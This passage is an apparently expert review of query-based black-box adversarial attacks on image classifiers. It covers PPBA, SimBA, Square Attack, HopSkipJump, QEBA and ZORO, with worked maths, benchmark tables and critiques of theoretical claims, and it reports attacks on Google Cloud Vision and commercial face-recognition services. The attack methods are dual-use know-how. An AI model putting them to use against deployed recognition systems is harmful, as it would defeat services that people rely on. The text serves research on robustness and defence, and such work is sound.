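The error is exactly the high-frequency part of δ, so there is none if δ lies entirely within the chosen frequencies.

Since the attacker has no δ to measure, Li and colleagues make z the unknown:

minimise ‖z‖₂ subject to F(x + Aᵀz) ≠ F(x)

The attacker proposes a z, multiplies it by Aᵀ and queries the model with the resulting image. No sparse-recovery algorithm runs at any stage.

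The simplest choice for Φ_k is the identity matrix. Each entry of z is then the amplitude of one cosine pattern, and the columns of Aᵀ are the k lowest-frequency patterns. For k = 1,500, Aᵀ would have 226 million entries, but the attacker doesn't need to store it and can instead write z into the low-frequency corner of a table of zeros and apply the inverse DCT. If the 1,500 amplitudes are split evenly over three colours, they fill a corner of about 22 by 22 per colour, a little smaller than the 28 by 28 block that worked best in Guo's noise test.

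A row of four pixels with k = 2 shows the arithmetic. The two lowest patterns are (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.653, 0.271, −0.271, −0.653). For z = (0.02, −0.01), the first pattern adds 0.01 to every pixel and the second adds (−0.0065, −0.0027, 0.0027, 0.0065), which gives

δ = Aᵀz ≈ (0.0035, 0.0073, 0.0127, 0.0165)

The row gets slightly brighter from left to right. Both z and δ have an l2 norm of √0.0005, or about 0.0224, so the attacker can enforce an l2 budget on z without computing δ. The largest entry is 0.02 in z but 0.0165 in δ, so the attacker has to enforce an l∞ budget on the pixels themselves.

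PPBA cannot produce a change to a single pixel, because its approximation loses part of such a change. Brightening only the first pixel by 0.02 produces the amplitudes (0.0100, 0.0131, 0.0100, 0.0054). Keeping the first two and transforming back gives (0.0135, 0.0085, 0.0015, −0.0035), which spreads the change across the row and loses about a third of its squared length.

### Three moves per amplitude

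PPBA starts from z = 0. At each step, it chooses whether to decrease each of the k amplitudes by ρ, leave it unchanged, or increase it by ρ. It applies all k choices at once, shrinks the new z if its norm exceeds the l2 budget, and queries the model once. If the margin loss has fallen, PPBA keeps the new z; otherwise it returns to the old one. It stops when the label changes or the queries run out.

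In their main experiments, Li and colleagues set ρ to 0.01. All three moves are equally likely at the start, so the first step changes about 1,000 of the 1,500 amplitudes. That step is about 0.01 · √1,000 = 0.32 long, and the budget is 5. SimBA-DCT instead changes a single amplitude by a larger amount.

Li and colleagues also prove that after T steps ‖δ‖₂ is at most √k · T · ρ. With k = 1,500, this bound exceeds the budget of 5 at the thirteenth step, so in practice the shrinking enforces the budget.

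The probabilities come from counts. For each amplitude and each move v, PPBA records e_v, the number of steps with that move that lowered the loss, and i_v, the number that did not. The move's success rate and its probability in the next step are

r_v = e_v / (e_v + i_v) and P(v) = r_v / (r_−ρ + r_0 + r_ρ)

All counts start at 1, so every success rate is 1/2 and every probability is 1/3. Suppose the first step increases a certain amplitude and the loss falls. Then e_ρ becomes 2, r_ρ becomes 2/3, and the probability of another increase rises to

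P(ρ) = (2/3) / (2/3 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 0.4

while the other two moves drop to 0.3 each. If the loss had not fallen, r_ρ would be 1/3, and the probability of an increase would drop to 0.25.

PPBA credits the outcome of each query to all 1,500 amplitudes alike, so after a successful step, an amplitude that moved the wrong way gets the same credit as one that moved the right way. If every amplitude affects the loss equally, each one's effect is about 1/32 of the typical combined effect of the 1,000 that move. The counts for any one amplitude are therefore mostly noise for hundreds of queries. They can still help, because slight biases in the right direction add up over 1,500 amplitudes.

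Li and colleagues assessed the steps by measuring how often one lowered the loss on 50 images. The rate stayed above 20 per cent for PPBA throughout the attack and was below 20 per cent for Bandits. If the loss were linear in z, half of random steps would lower it, so curvature already matters at this step size.

### Results on three networks

Li and colleagues attacked ResNet50, VGG-16 and Inception v3 on 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class. An attack succeeded if it caused any wrong label within 2,000 queries and an l2 budget of 5. They chose the 2,000-query limit because they considered the 10,000 queries allowed in earlier work unrealistic.

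They chose k by testing values on another 100 photographs, and used 1,500 for ResNet50, 2,000 for VGG-16 and 4,000 for Inception v3. With too few amplitudes the attack often failed, and with too many it needed more steps. To isolate the effect of the counts, a version called PRBA used the same three moves in the same low-frequency space but always chose among them with equal probability.

The table gives the success rate under the l2 budget, followed by the average number of queries over successful attacks.

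| Attack | ResNet50 | VGG-16 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 52.0%, 1,078 | 60.7%, 1,013 | 26.1%, 1,146 |
| Bandits | 74.7%, 621 | 78.6%, 565 | 55.9%, 701 |
| SimBA-DCT | 87.0%, 604 | 88.5%, 563 | 61.2%, 672 |
| PRBA | 82.9%, 540 | 88.5%, 489 | 62.1%, 580 |
| PPBA | 84.8%, 430 | 90.3%, 392 | 65.3%, 546 |

PPBA used the fewest queries on every network and had the highest success rate on two of them. On ResNet50, SimBA-DCT fooled the classifier on about 22 more of the 1,000 photographs than PPBA did within the query limit, although PPBA needed fewer queries where it succeeded.

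Averaging queries over successes alone favours an attack that fails on hard images, so Li and colleagues also averaged over all images, counting each failure as the full 2,000 queries. On this measure PPBA averaged 668 queries on ResNet50 and SimBA-DCT 779. The largest gap was on VGG-16, with 548 against 722, which is the source of the paper's claim of up to 24 per cent fewer queries. The paper also reports the area under the curve of success rate against queries, but this adds no further evidence because it equals 2,000 minus the average over all images, apart from small discrepancies.

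The limit of 2,000 queries affects the ranking. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Guo and four co-authors reported a 97.8 per cent success rate for SimBA-DCT, with a median of 582 queries but an average of 1,283. The average is higher because some images took far more queries than most, and many of those count as failures under a low limit.

Most of the improvement over NES came from the low-frequency restriction, and comparatively little came from the learned probabilities. When Li and colleagues drew NES's random vectors from the low-frequency space, its success rate on ResNet50 rose from 52.0 to 79.2 per cent. Using a random Gaussian matrix instead of the cosine patterns brought no gain. Bandits succeeded on 54.1 per cent of the photographs without its square tiles, 74.7 per cent with them, and 78.3 per cent with the cosine patterns instead. The learned probabilities, which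 PPBA uses and PRBA does not, added 1.9 percentage points on ResNet50 and cut the queries per success by 20 per cent.

Under an l∞ budget of 0.05, PPBA succeeded on 96.6 per cent of the photographs against ResNet50, 98.2 per cent against VGG-16 and 67.9 per cent against Inception v3. SimBA-DCT reached 88.4, 91.9 and 64.2 per cent. This budget allows perturbations with a much larger l2 norm than an l2 budget of 5 does, which helps explain why the success rates are higher than under the l2 budget. Bandits needed fewer queries per success than PPBA on ResNet50 (409 against 427) and VGG-16 (238 against 337), but failed on more images.

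Li and colleagues also used PPBA to attack Google Cloud Vision on 50 photographs, with an l∞ budget of 16/255 and a ρ of 0.1. They tried to remove the service's three highest-ranked labels for each photograph. The attack succeeded on 84 per cent of the photographs, with an average of 314 queries per success, which cost about 47 cents at the time. Because the sample was small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 71 to 92 per cent.

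### The white-box existence test

When PPBA fails, either the search ran out of queries or the low-frequency space contains no adversarial perturbation within the budget. Li and colleagues tested the second possibility on the 100 photographs they had set aside for choosing k. They ran the basic iterative method (BIM), a white-box attack that takes repeated steps along the gradient, once with all frequencies and once with only the k lowest. Both versions succeeded on every photograph against every network.

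Suitable perturbations therefore exist even for Inception v3. PPBA failed on more than a third of its test photographs with that model, probably because a suitable perturbation is hard to find with 2,000 queries.

The low-frequency perturbations were also much shorter. These are their average l2 norms:

| Frequencies available to BIM | ResNet50 | VGG-16 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.03 | 3.90 | 5.00 |
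| The k lowest | 2.06 | 1.70 | 1.86 |

On ResNet50, the average norm of the perturbations BIM found fell from 4.03 in the full space to 2.06 in the low-frequency space. These figures cannot show that the smallest adversarial perturbations are low-frequency. Every low-frequency perturbation also belongs to the full space, so the smallest one in the full space is at least as short as the smallest low-frequency one. The shorter perturbations were therefore available to BIM in the full space too, but BIM stops at an adversarial image without looking for the nearest one.

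Step size may explain much of the difference. BIM usually changes every variable by the same fixed amount, following the sign of the gradient. With the same change per variable, a step in 150,528 variables is ten times as long as a step in 1,500, so it overshoots by more. Li and colleagues do not give the step sizes, so this is a conjecture. The average of 5.00 on Inception v3 is consistent with it, because it equals the l2 budget of the main experiments, which suggests that BIM went straight to the limit.

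Li and colleagues describe the smaller norms as consistent with Guo's findings. In Guo's white-box test, however, the attack tried to minimise the norm, and restricting it to low frequencies made the norm larger. Such a restriction cannot lower the true minimum.

### PPBA beside later attacks

Li and colleagues did not compare PPBA with Square Attack, a score-based random search over pixels that appeared as a preprint in late 2019. Under an l∞ budget, Square Attack starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour channel in a stripe up or down by the full ε. It then changes square patches at random positions and keeps each change that lowers the loss.

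The stripes are sparse in frequency but not low-frequency. They do not vary from top to bottom, so on a 224 by 224 image at most 672 of the 150,528 amplitudes are non-zero, and these extend to the highest horizontal frequencies. The squares soon remove this sparsity.

*Square Attack* (2019), by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, compares its attack with SimBA-DCT under an l2 budget. In one set of results, SimBA-DCT needed an average of 647, 563 and 421 queries on three networks, and Square Attack needed 352, 287 and 217. PPBA's saving over SimBA-DCT was smaller, at 19 to 30 per cent fewer queries per success.

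The survey in *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) lists the published figures for PPBA and Square Attack together, without rerunning either attack. The table gives the survey's success rates and average query counts.

| Budget and network | PPBA | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|
| l2 of 5, ResNet50 | 84.8%, 668 | 99.3%, 616 |
| l2 of 5, Inception v3 | 65.3%, 1,051 | 92.2%, 1,100 |
| l∞ of 0.05, ResNet50 | 96.6%, 481 | 100%, 73 |
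| l∞ of 0.05, Inception v3 | 67.9%, 1,026 | 99.7%, 197 |

Mahmood and Rathbun warn that success rates are comparable only when papers define success by the same conditions. The three conditions they check are a wrong label, a norm budget and a query limit. They list PPBA as having no query limit, although Li and colleagues counted every attack that passed 2,000 queries as a failure. The PPBA averages in the table count each of those failures as 2,000 queries. PPBA averaged 430 queries per success on ResNet50 under the l2 budget, fewer than Square Attack's 616, but it reached that average by giving up on more of the hard images.

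The l∞ result on Inception v3 still clearly favours Square Attack. Its successful attacks averaged 197 queries, so fewer than one in ten can have taken more than 2,000, because those alone would have raised the average to 200. Under PPBA's query limit, Square Attack would therefore still have fooled the network on at least 89 per cent of the images, against 67.9 per cent for PPBA. The two papers used different random samples of ImageNet, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 21 points. The l2 results do not support the same conclusion, because with an average of 616 queries, up to 30 per cent of the successes could have taken more than 2,000.

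In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) reimplemented PPBA and 15 other score-based attacks in a common code base and tested them on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Square Attack performed best among the attacks based on random search, which include PPBA and SimBA. SignHunter, which estimates the signs of the gradient's entries, performed best among the attacks based on gradient estimation.

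Zheng and colleagues also varied the l∞ budget on ResNet-50. They place PPBA below the leading group but among the attacks that still performed well. At a budget of 32/255, every attack except NES reached a 100 per cent success rate, so those attacks differ only at smaller budgets. At 1/255, the best attack succeeded 31 per cent of the time.

Zheng and colleagues also found that most attacks needed more queries and succeeded less often against the newer networks ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 than against ResNet-50 and VGG-19. PPBA's original results come from older networks, so they may overstate how well it works against newer ones.

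### Surrogates and the position by 2026

The best score-based attacks in *BlackboxBench* all used a surrogate, a network that the attacker controls and that does the same task as the target. The attacker can compute the surrogate's gradients exactly and use them to choose which directions to try on the target. MCG and PRGF, the two strongest attacks overall, both do this. They use far more information than PPBA, which needs no other model and no training images, so their lead over PPBA reflects the benefit of a good surrogate as well as the quality of the search.

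*Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) kept SimBA's procedure of trying one direction at a time but replaced the cosine patterns with directions derived from surrogate networks. In untargeted attacks on 300 ImageNet photographs, SimBA-DCT succeeded every time, with an average of 909 queries. The version with surrogates needed between a third and a half as many queries and produced perturbations about half as long. TREMBA, another attack that relies on a surrogate, needed an average of 27 queries on a ResNet34 under an l∞ budget of 0.05, according to figures collected by Mahmood and Rathbun.

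Surrogates do not always produce such a clear gain. In *Consistency-Sensitivity Guided Ensemble Black-Box Adversarial Attacks in Low-Dimensional Spaces*, Yuan and He trained several surrogates on the target's outputs for a single image. Their attack averaged 190 queries on Inception v3 and failed on 1.8 per cent of images, while they list Square Attack as averaging 197 queries and failing on 0.3 per cent. They give the l∞ budget as 16/255, or about 0.063, but their figures for Square Attack match those published for the tighter budget of 0.05, so the comparison probably favours Yuan and He's method. They did not include PPBA.

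Researchers have used the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES) extensively in score-based attacks, according to *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision based Attacks* (2026). CMA-ES draws candidates from a Gaussian distribution and reshapes the distribution around those that did best. PPBA also adapts its sampling to past results, but unlike CMA-ES, it treats each amplitude separately and doesn't learn which ones should change together. For 1,500 amplitudes, full CMA-ES would have to track about 1.1 million variances and covariances.

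*BlackboxBench* covers attacks published up to 2023 and appears to be the latest broad comparison that includes PPBA, so PPBA's rank among the attacks of 2025 and 2026 is uncertain. Square Attack averaged 73 queries and TREMBA 27, in line with the dozens that *Random Logit Scaling* reports for powerful score-based attacks in 2026, while PPBA's averages were in the hundreds. Now that undefended networks are this easy to fool, some research has turned to harder settings. *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision based Attacks* studies attackers who see only labels, while Fu and colleagues and Javeri and colleagues propose defences that make the returned scores less useful to an attacker.

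## What a low-frequency projection guarantees and what it does not

Li and colleagues point out that an orthogonal matrix leaves the length of every vector unchanged. They conclude that PPBA's projection matrix Φ_k, if orthogonal, guarantees the restricted isometry property (RIP) that compressed sensing requires. If they are right, the recovery theorems of Candes, Romberg and Tao would apply to the attack. Li and colleagues do not check the claim further, but a vector with a single non-zero entry is enough to test it.

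### The restricted isometry claim

The matrix that acts on the amplitudes is Φ = [Φ_k, 0], and only its first block is orthogonal. Let v be the vector of DCT amplitudes with a 1 at the highest frequency and zeros elsewhere. It is 1-sparse and has length 1, but its nonzero entry multiplies a column of zeros, so Φv = 0. The lower bound in the RIP then requires 1 − κ_1 ≤ 0. Since Φ never lengthens a vector, κ_1 is exactly 1, and so is κ_s for every larger s. Neither recovery guarantee therefore applies. The l1 theorem requires κ_3s + 3κ_4s < 2, but the sum is 4, and CoSaMP requires κ_4s ≤ 0.1. Adding rows leaves the constant at 1 as long as Φ omits even one frequency.

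In the row of four pixels with k = 2, the third cosine pattern is (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5). Adding 0.02 times this pattern changes every pixel by 0.01 but leaves both readings at zero, so no algorithm could tell from them whether there was a perturbation.

Li and colleagues assume that δ is low-frequency, which rules out such vectors. Within the chosen band, Φ preserves the length of every vector exactly, sparse or not. But there are as many readings as unknown amplitudes, so sparse recovery is unnecessary. With the simplest Φ_k, the identity matrix, each reading is also a single amplitude rather than a mixture of several.

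Replacing the l2 norm with the l1 norm in the recovery step would not change the result. The readings fix the first k amplitudes, and both norms are smallest when the others are zero, so the solution is Aᵀz for both. The choice of norm matters only when z can vary, and in that case the l2 norm does not favor sparse perturbations. For example, a perturbation with one nonzero amplitude of 5 and another with 1,500 nonzero amplitudes of 0.129 both have an l2 norm of 5, but their l1 norms are 5 and 194.

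Compressed sensing also does not limit how many queries PPBA needs. Its theorems give the number of measurements that identify an unknown vector, but PPBA chooses its "measurements" z itself and uses queries to find out which z lowers the loss.

### What orthogonality does guarantee

The rows of A are orthogonal and have length 1, so ‖Aᵀz‖₂ = ‖z‖₂. The attacker can therefore enforce an l2 budget on z, and a step in z changes the image by the same length. Clipping the perturbed image to the range from 0 to 1 never lengthens the perturbation, but it can reintroduce high frequencies. For example, if a smooth perturbation brightens a region that contains white pixels, clipping leaves those pixels unchanged and creates sharp edges in the perturbation around them.

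Li and colleagues use the orthogonality to derive the bound ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √k · T · ρ. The bound is correct, although one line of their proof equates the norm with a trace that is really its square; the conclusion holds once both sides are squared. But the bound has no practical effect, because over all 2,000 steps, with k = 1,500 and ρ = 0.01, it is about 775, while the budget is 5. Even an all-black image and an all-white one are only √150,528, or about 388, apart.

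A random-walk estimate is more realistic. A typical early step changes about 1,000 amplitudes by 0.01 each. If the accepted steps pointed in unrelated directions, each would add about 0.1 to the squared length, and the norm would reach 5 after 250 of them. That would take 1,250 queries at an acceptance rate of 20 per cent, which PPBA exceeded in tests. Successful attacks on ResNet50 averaged 430 queries, so many of them probably ended before the budget had any effect.

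Orthogonality cannot show that the band contains an adversarial perturbation, or that a search will find it. The evidence for those claims is experimental.

### A random matrix as a control

The paper's most informative experiment compares the low-frequency matrix with a random Gaussian matrix as ways to shrink NES's search space. The table gives the success rates Li and colleagues measured under the l2 budget.

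| Source of NES's random vectors | ResNet50 | VGG-16 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image space | 52.0% | 60.7% | 26.1% |
| Random Gaussian matrix | 50.7% | 59.0% | 25.1% |
| Low-frequency matrix | 79.2% | 78.3% | 48.7% |

The Gaussian matrix made no clear difference, since gaps of one or two points are within the sampling error for 1,000 photographs. Compressed sensing recommends this type of matrix because it is the standard example of one that satisfies the RIP. Gaussian matrices also satisfy the RIP for vectors that are sparse in the DCT basis, because rotating a Gaussian matrix gives another Gaussian matrix. Li and colleagues do not state the size of theirs, so it is unknown how sparse a vector must be for the RIP to hold. The matrix that raised the success rate on ResNet50 by 27 points violates the RIP.

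To see why, suppose the loss is linear near the image, so that L(x + δ) = L(x) + gᵀδ, where g is the gradient. If δ must lie in a given subspace and have length at most ε, the loss can fall by at most ε times the length of g's projection onto that subspace. For a random subspace of dimension k, the projection has on average k/d of g's squared length. With k = 1,500 and d = 150,528 this is about 1 per cent, so the projection is about a tenth as long as g, and the same fall in the loss needs a perturbation about ten times as long. An image with an adversarial perturbation of length 0.5 in the full space would need one of length about 5 in the random subspace, which is the entire budget.

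Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, had already proved that the smallest adversarial perturbation in a random k-dimensional subspace is about √(d/k) times as long as the smallest one overall. Their first theorem covers affine classifiers, whose scores are linear functions of the pixels plus constants. By this theorem, with 1,000 classes and k = 1,500, the ratio is between 9.2 and 11 with about 95 per cent probability.

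Fawzi and colleagues extended the result to classifiers with curved decision boundaries, the surfaces on which two classes have equal scores, provided that the curvature is small. When k is 1 per cent of d, a ball with a radius at least 500 times the image's distance from the boundary must be able to touch the boundary at any point, from either side, without crossing it. They could not measure the curvature directly in so many dimensions, so they plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundary, which looked nearly flat except where several classes met. They also tested the prediction by using their access to the network to search for minimal perturbations. On 1,000 images with VGG-19, the average ratio at k = 0.01d was 4 per cent above √(d/k).

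Fawzi and colleagues took the result as a warning because a perturbation ten times the minimum size may still be invisible. An attacker with the gradient can easily find one even in a random subspace, but the attacker in Li and colleagues' experiment has to find one within 2,000 queries.

A larger white-box test supports the same scaling. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) attacked a ResNet50 on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, drawing a new random subspace for each. Under an l2 budget ε, the success rate depended almost entirely on ε√(k/d). Under an l∞ budget, with the attack confined to randomly chosen pixels, it depended on ε · k/d. An attacker limited to 1 per cent of the pixels would therefore need a hundred times the l∞ budget to succeed as often. A budget of 0.01 for the whole image would become 1 on the chosen pixels,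 which is the full range from black to white. Godfrey and colleagues emphasise that their results are for random subspaces and that attacks in particular subspaces can succeed more often.

The Gaussian matrix does not make NES much worse, even though a random subspace contains little of the gradient, because ordinary NES already works in a small random subspace, apart from clipping. Its 2,000 queries can measure at most 1,000 two-sided slopes, and under an l2 budget it moves the image along sums of the vectors it has probed. Its perturbation before clipping therefore lies in the span of at most 1,000 random vectors, or at most 0.7 per cent of the image's dimensions. The Gaussian matrix only replaces one random subspace with another. The low-frequency matrix improves the attack because its subspace contains much more of the gradient than its dimension alone would suggest.

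### How many frequencies to keep

Li and colleagues tried to derive a value of k from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. For any n points in d dimensions and any tolerance τ between 0 and 1, the lemma guarantees a linear map into k dimensions, with k > 8 ln(n)/τ², that preserves all squared distances between the points to within a factor of 1 ± τ. They could not determine n, the number of points in the low-frequency space, so they left the theory to future work and chose k by experiment.

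In the lemma, n is the number of points, but the low-frequency space contains infinitely many, so n would have to be the size of some chosen sample. For a sample of a million points, k is 442 at a tolerance of 0.5 and 11,052 at a tolerance of 0.1. The lemma also guarantees only that some suitable map exists. A map that deletes high frequencies may not be suitable, because it merges any two points that differ only in those frequencies. Most importantly, the formula for k includes neither the classifier nor its loss, yet Li and colleagues found that the best k depended on the network.

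The share of the gradient in the band explains why PPBA often failed when the band had too few frequencies and needed more queries when it had too many. If the band contains a share p of the gradient's squared length, b random directions within it capture a share of about p·b/k when b is well below k. A narrow band has a small p, and no number of queries can recover the part of the gradient outside it. Widening the band increases p, but once the most useful frequencies are included, p grows more slowly than k, so each direction captures less of the gradient.

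The best k should then depend on the query budget as well as on the network. PPBA's values, between 1,500 and 4,000, are of the same order as its limit of 2,000 queries, and Guo used 37,632 dimensions for NES when the limit was 100,000. This is only suggestive, because in Guo's boundary attack large blocks did best early and small ones did better later. Li and colleagues also tested k on only 100 photographs, where a success rate near 85 per cent has a margin of error of about 7 points. The experiments therefore give a reasonable range for k but not a precise optimum.

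### Reading a gradient from labels

The same calculation applies to an attacker who sees only labels. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, showed how such an attacker can estimate the direction of the gradient. Let S(x) be the margin by which the wrong label is winning, so that S is positive for adversarial images and zero on the decision boundary. The attacker cannot see S, but can see its sign. At a point on the boundary, a small step h along a random unit vector u changes S from zero to about h·uᵀ∇S. The returned label therefore shows whether u points along the gradient or against it. Averaging over b such vectors gives the estimate

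ĝ = (1/b) Σ_i φ(x + h·u_i) u_i

where φ is +1 if the image is adversarial and −1 if it is not.

HopSkipJump starts from an image that already has a wrong label and works towards the original photograph, repeating three operations.

1. A binary search along the line between the current image and the photograph finds a point very close to the boundary, on the adversarial side.
2. About 100 queries, and more in later rounds, estimate the gradient's direction at that point.
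3. The attack takes a step in this direction, further into the adversarial region, and halves the step until the result still has a wrong label.

The binary search never lands exactly on the boundary, so one of the two labels tends to be more common among the probes. If all 100 probes returned +1, the formula would average 100 random vectors, and the estimate would be pure noise. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright therefore subtract the average label from each φ before multiplying by u_i, which makes the estimate zero in this case. They prove that the subtraction reduces the variance whenever the labels are sufficiently unbalanced.

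They also bound the bias that comes from using a finite step. If the gradient of S changes by at most λ times the distance moved, the cosine of the angle between the expected estimate and the true gradient is at least

1 − 9λ²h²d² / (8‖∇S‖²)

Because d appears squared, they make h proportional to 1/d. The bound describes the average over all possible probes. A single estimate from 100 probes is far less accurate, as the theorem in the next part shows.

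On 100 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet-50, HopSkipJump's untargeted attack reached a median l2 distance of 9.75 after 1,000 queries, 2.30 after 5,000 and 0.84 after 20,000. The boundary attack's medians at the same query counts were 36.86, 31.95 and 2.71. Targeted attacks were much harder, and HopSkipJump's median was still 10.95 after 20,000 queries.

### QEBA's theorem

HopSkipJump draws its probes from the whole image space. An earlier label-only attack, qFool, drew them from a smaller subspace to save queries. Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019), in *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack*, argued that a limited number of random vectors covers a small space more evenly than a large one. The same would be true of a random subspace, which brings no gain, so a full explanation must also include how much of the gradient lies in the subspace.

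Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, supplied the missing term. They are a different team from PPBA's, and presented their attack at the same conference. QEBA follows HopSkipJump but draws each probe as u = Wv, where the k columns of W span the chosen subspace and v is a random unit vector of length k. In the notation used here, their theorem states that as h goes to zero

E[cos(ĝ, ∇S)] = c_k √(p·b/k)

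where c_k lies between 2/π and 1 and is close to 0.80 for large k. The theorem assumes that x lies on the boundary, that the gradient of S varies smoothly around it, that the probes are orthogonal to each other, and that the columns of W are orthogonal and have length 1. For a finite h there is also a lower bound, which weakens as the probe size and the curvature of S increase.

To prove this for very small h, suppose first that W spans the whole space, and let a_i be the component of the gradient's direction along u_i. The label returned for u_i has the same sign as a_i, so each probe adds |a_i| to the dot product of the estimate and the gradient's direction. The sum of b orthogonal unit vectors has length √b, so the cosine is Σ|a_i|/√b. Its average is √b times the expected size of one component, which is about 0.80/√k in k dimensions. If W spans only part of the space, the estimate can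 match only the part of the gradient inside W, which multiplies the cosine by √p.

For the whole image space, p = 1 and k = d, and 100 probes give an expected cosine of about 0.02. A random subspace has p ≈ k/d, so k cancels out and the expected cosine is again about 0.02. PPBA's Gaussian control produced the same result for NES, a score-based attack.

Li, Xu and colleagues found that √p can reach 0.5 in a subspace with a sixteenth of the image's dimensions, which means that 6 per cent of the dimensions hold 25 per cent of the gradient's squared length. They put the resulting cosine at around 0.06, but their formula gives 0.04, and no more than 0.052 even with c_k at its upper limit of 1. The subspace therefore improves on the full space by a factor of two, the same gain HopSkipJump would get from four times as many probes.

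### Resizing, cosines and learned patterns

QEBA comes in three versions, each with a subspace of 9,408 dimensions. QEBA-S draws noise on a grid of 56 by 56 pixels per colour and enlarges it to 224 by 224 by bilinear interpolation. QEBA-F draws noise for the 56 by 56 lowest DCT frequencies of each colour. QEBA-I collects gradients from five other networks on 280,000 images and uses PCA to find the 9,408 patterns that account for most of their variation. It therefore needs access to other networks, but these need not share the target's training data.

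The theorem applies directly to QEBA-F and QEBA-I, because cosine patterns and principal components are orthogonal. QEBA-S uses bilinear enlargement, which spreads each grid value into a small tent-shaped pattern that overlaps its neighbours. These patterns violate the condition on W, so the formula is only an approximation for QEBA-S.

Li, Xu and colleagues ran targeted attacks on a ResNet-18 using 50 pairs of ImageNet photographs. Each attack had to alter one photograph so that the model gave it the label of the other. The table gives the share of pairs for which the attack brought the mean squared error below 0.001, which corresponds to an l2 distance of 12.3.

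| Space for the probes | 5,000 queries | 10,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image (HopSkipJump) | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| Resized grid (QEBA-S) | 40% | 74% | 98% |
| Low frequencies (QEBA-F) | 42% | 76% | 96% |
| PCA patterns (QEBA-I) | 36% | 74% | 98% |

All three versions clearly beat the full space, but the differences between them are too small to rank, since a single pair changes a score by 2 points. The DCT has no visible advantage over simple resizing, probably because both keep the smooth part of the gradient. PCA shows no clear advantage either, although it learns from actual gradients. Li, Xu and colleagues suggest that 280,000 examples were too few for a space of 150,528 dimensions.

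Li, Xu and colleagues also attacked two commercial face-recognition services, Face++ and Microsoft Azure, using one pair of images for each. On Face++, after about 6,100 queries, the mean squared error was 0.0144 with HopSkipJump and 0.0026 with QEBA-F. Such services receive images with 256 brightness steps per colour. A probe of the size used in the offline tests would change a typical pixel by less than a thousandth of one step, so an attack on a real service needs much larger probes than the theorem assumes. To limit the error, they round each image before sending it and use the change that remains after rounding in their estimate.

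In the offline tests, QEBA-F needed roughly half as many queries as HopSkipJump. At 10,000 queries it succeeded on 76 per cent of the pairs, somewhat below HopSkipJump's 84 per cent at 20,000. Under a stricter limit on the mean squared error, 0.0001, the figures were 30 and 28 per cent. The theorem might suggest that QEBA-F would need only a quarter of the queries, if its estimates are as good as those from four times as many full-space probes. But the theorem bounds the accuracy of a single gradient estimate, while the attack also uses queries for binary searches and step sizes, and doubling the accuracy of each step need not cut the number of steps by any fixed factor.

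Li, Xu and colleagues describe the theorem as proving that their subspaces are optimal, but its formula takes p as given. The theorem shows how much a subspace helps when p is known, and an attacker who sees only labels cannot directly measure p on the target.

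## 2020: recovering a sparse gradient from few queries

PPBA searches over perturbations without running a sparse-recovery algorithm. ZORO, by Cai and colleagues, uses such an algorithm to recover the gradient of the loss from the loss's slopes along random directions. ZORO is a general method for minimising a function using only its values, and one of its tests was an attack on an image classifier.

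### Slopes as linear measurements

Let g be the gradient of the loss L at the image x, and let z be a vector of random signs, +1 or −1 for each pixel value. If L is twice differentiable, Taylor's theorem gives

L(x + hz) = L(x) + h·zᵀg + (h²/2)·zᵀMz

where M is the matrix of second derivatives at some point between x and x + hz. Subtracting L(x) and dividing by h leaves

(L(x + hz) − L(x))/h = zᵀg + (h/2)·zᵀMz

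The term zᵀg is an exact linear measurement of the gradient, and the other term is an error due to curvature. Let H be a bound on the sum of the absolute values of the entries of M. Since z contains only signs, zᵀMz adds and subtracts these entries, so its absolute value is at most H and the curvature error is at most hH/2. If each loss value can also be wrong by up to σ, for example because the service rounds its scores, the slope can have a further error of up to 2σ/h.

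For m probes, the sign vectors divided by √m form the rows of the sensing matrix A, and the slopes divided by √m form the readings y = Ag + e, where the error e has length at most 2σ/h + hH/2.

Suppose an image has four values and only the third affects the loss, with g = (0, 0, 0.5, 0). The probes (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, −1, −1) give slopes of 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. The first slope is the value of the non-zero entry, and the signs of the other two match the probes' signs only in the third position. With well-chosen signs, 19 slopes are enough to find a single non-zero entry among 150,528. Random signs and more non-zero entries require more slopes, but the number still grows only with the logarithm of d.

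### The LASSO method

Wang, Du and colleagues had already recovered gradients from sign probes in *Stochastic Zeroth-order Optimization in High Dimensions* (2017), though not for classifiers. They assumed a convex function with a bound H on its second derivatives, like the one above. They also assumed that the gradient has at most s non-zero entries at every point, though the positions of these entries may change from point to point. As an example, they mention tuning a learning system whose performance depends on only a few of its settings.

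Their method does not query x itself. It divides each value L(x + hz_i) by h to get a reading y_i, and treats L(x)/h as one more unknown, μ. It then fits the readings with the LASSO, a form of least squares that penalises the l1 norm:

minimise (1/m) Σ_i (y_i − z_iᵀv − μ)² + θ(‖v‖₁ + |μ|)

The solution v is the estimate of the gradient, and a larger penalty weight θ sets more of its entries to zero. Wang and colleagues prove that if m is at least of the order of s² log d, the largest error in any entry is, with high probability, of the order of

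(σ/h)·√(log d / m) + hH

Here σ is the typical size of random noise that averages to zero, so more probes reduce its effect. With the best choice of h, the error is on the order of √(σH)·(log d / m)^(1/4), so halving the error takes sixteen times as many queries.

The condition on m requires many queries for images. With a constant of 1 and d = 150,528, s² log d is about 149,500 at s = 112, so for larger s the method has no proven advantage over probing one value at a time.

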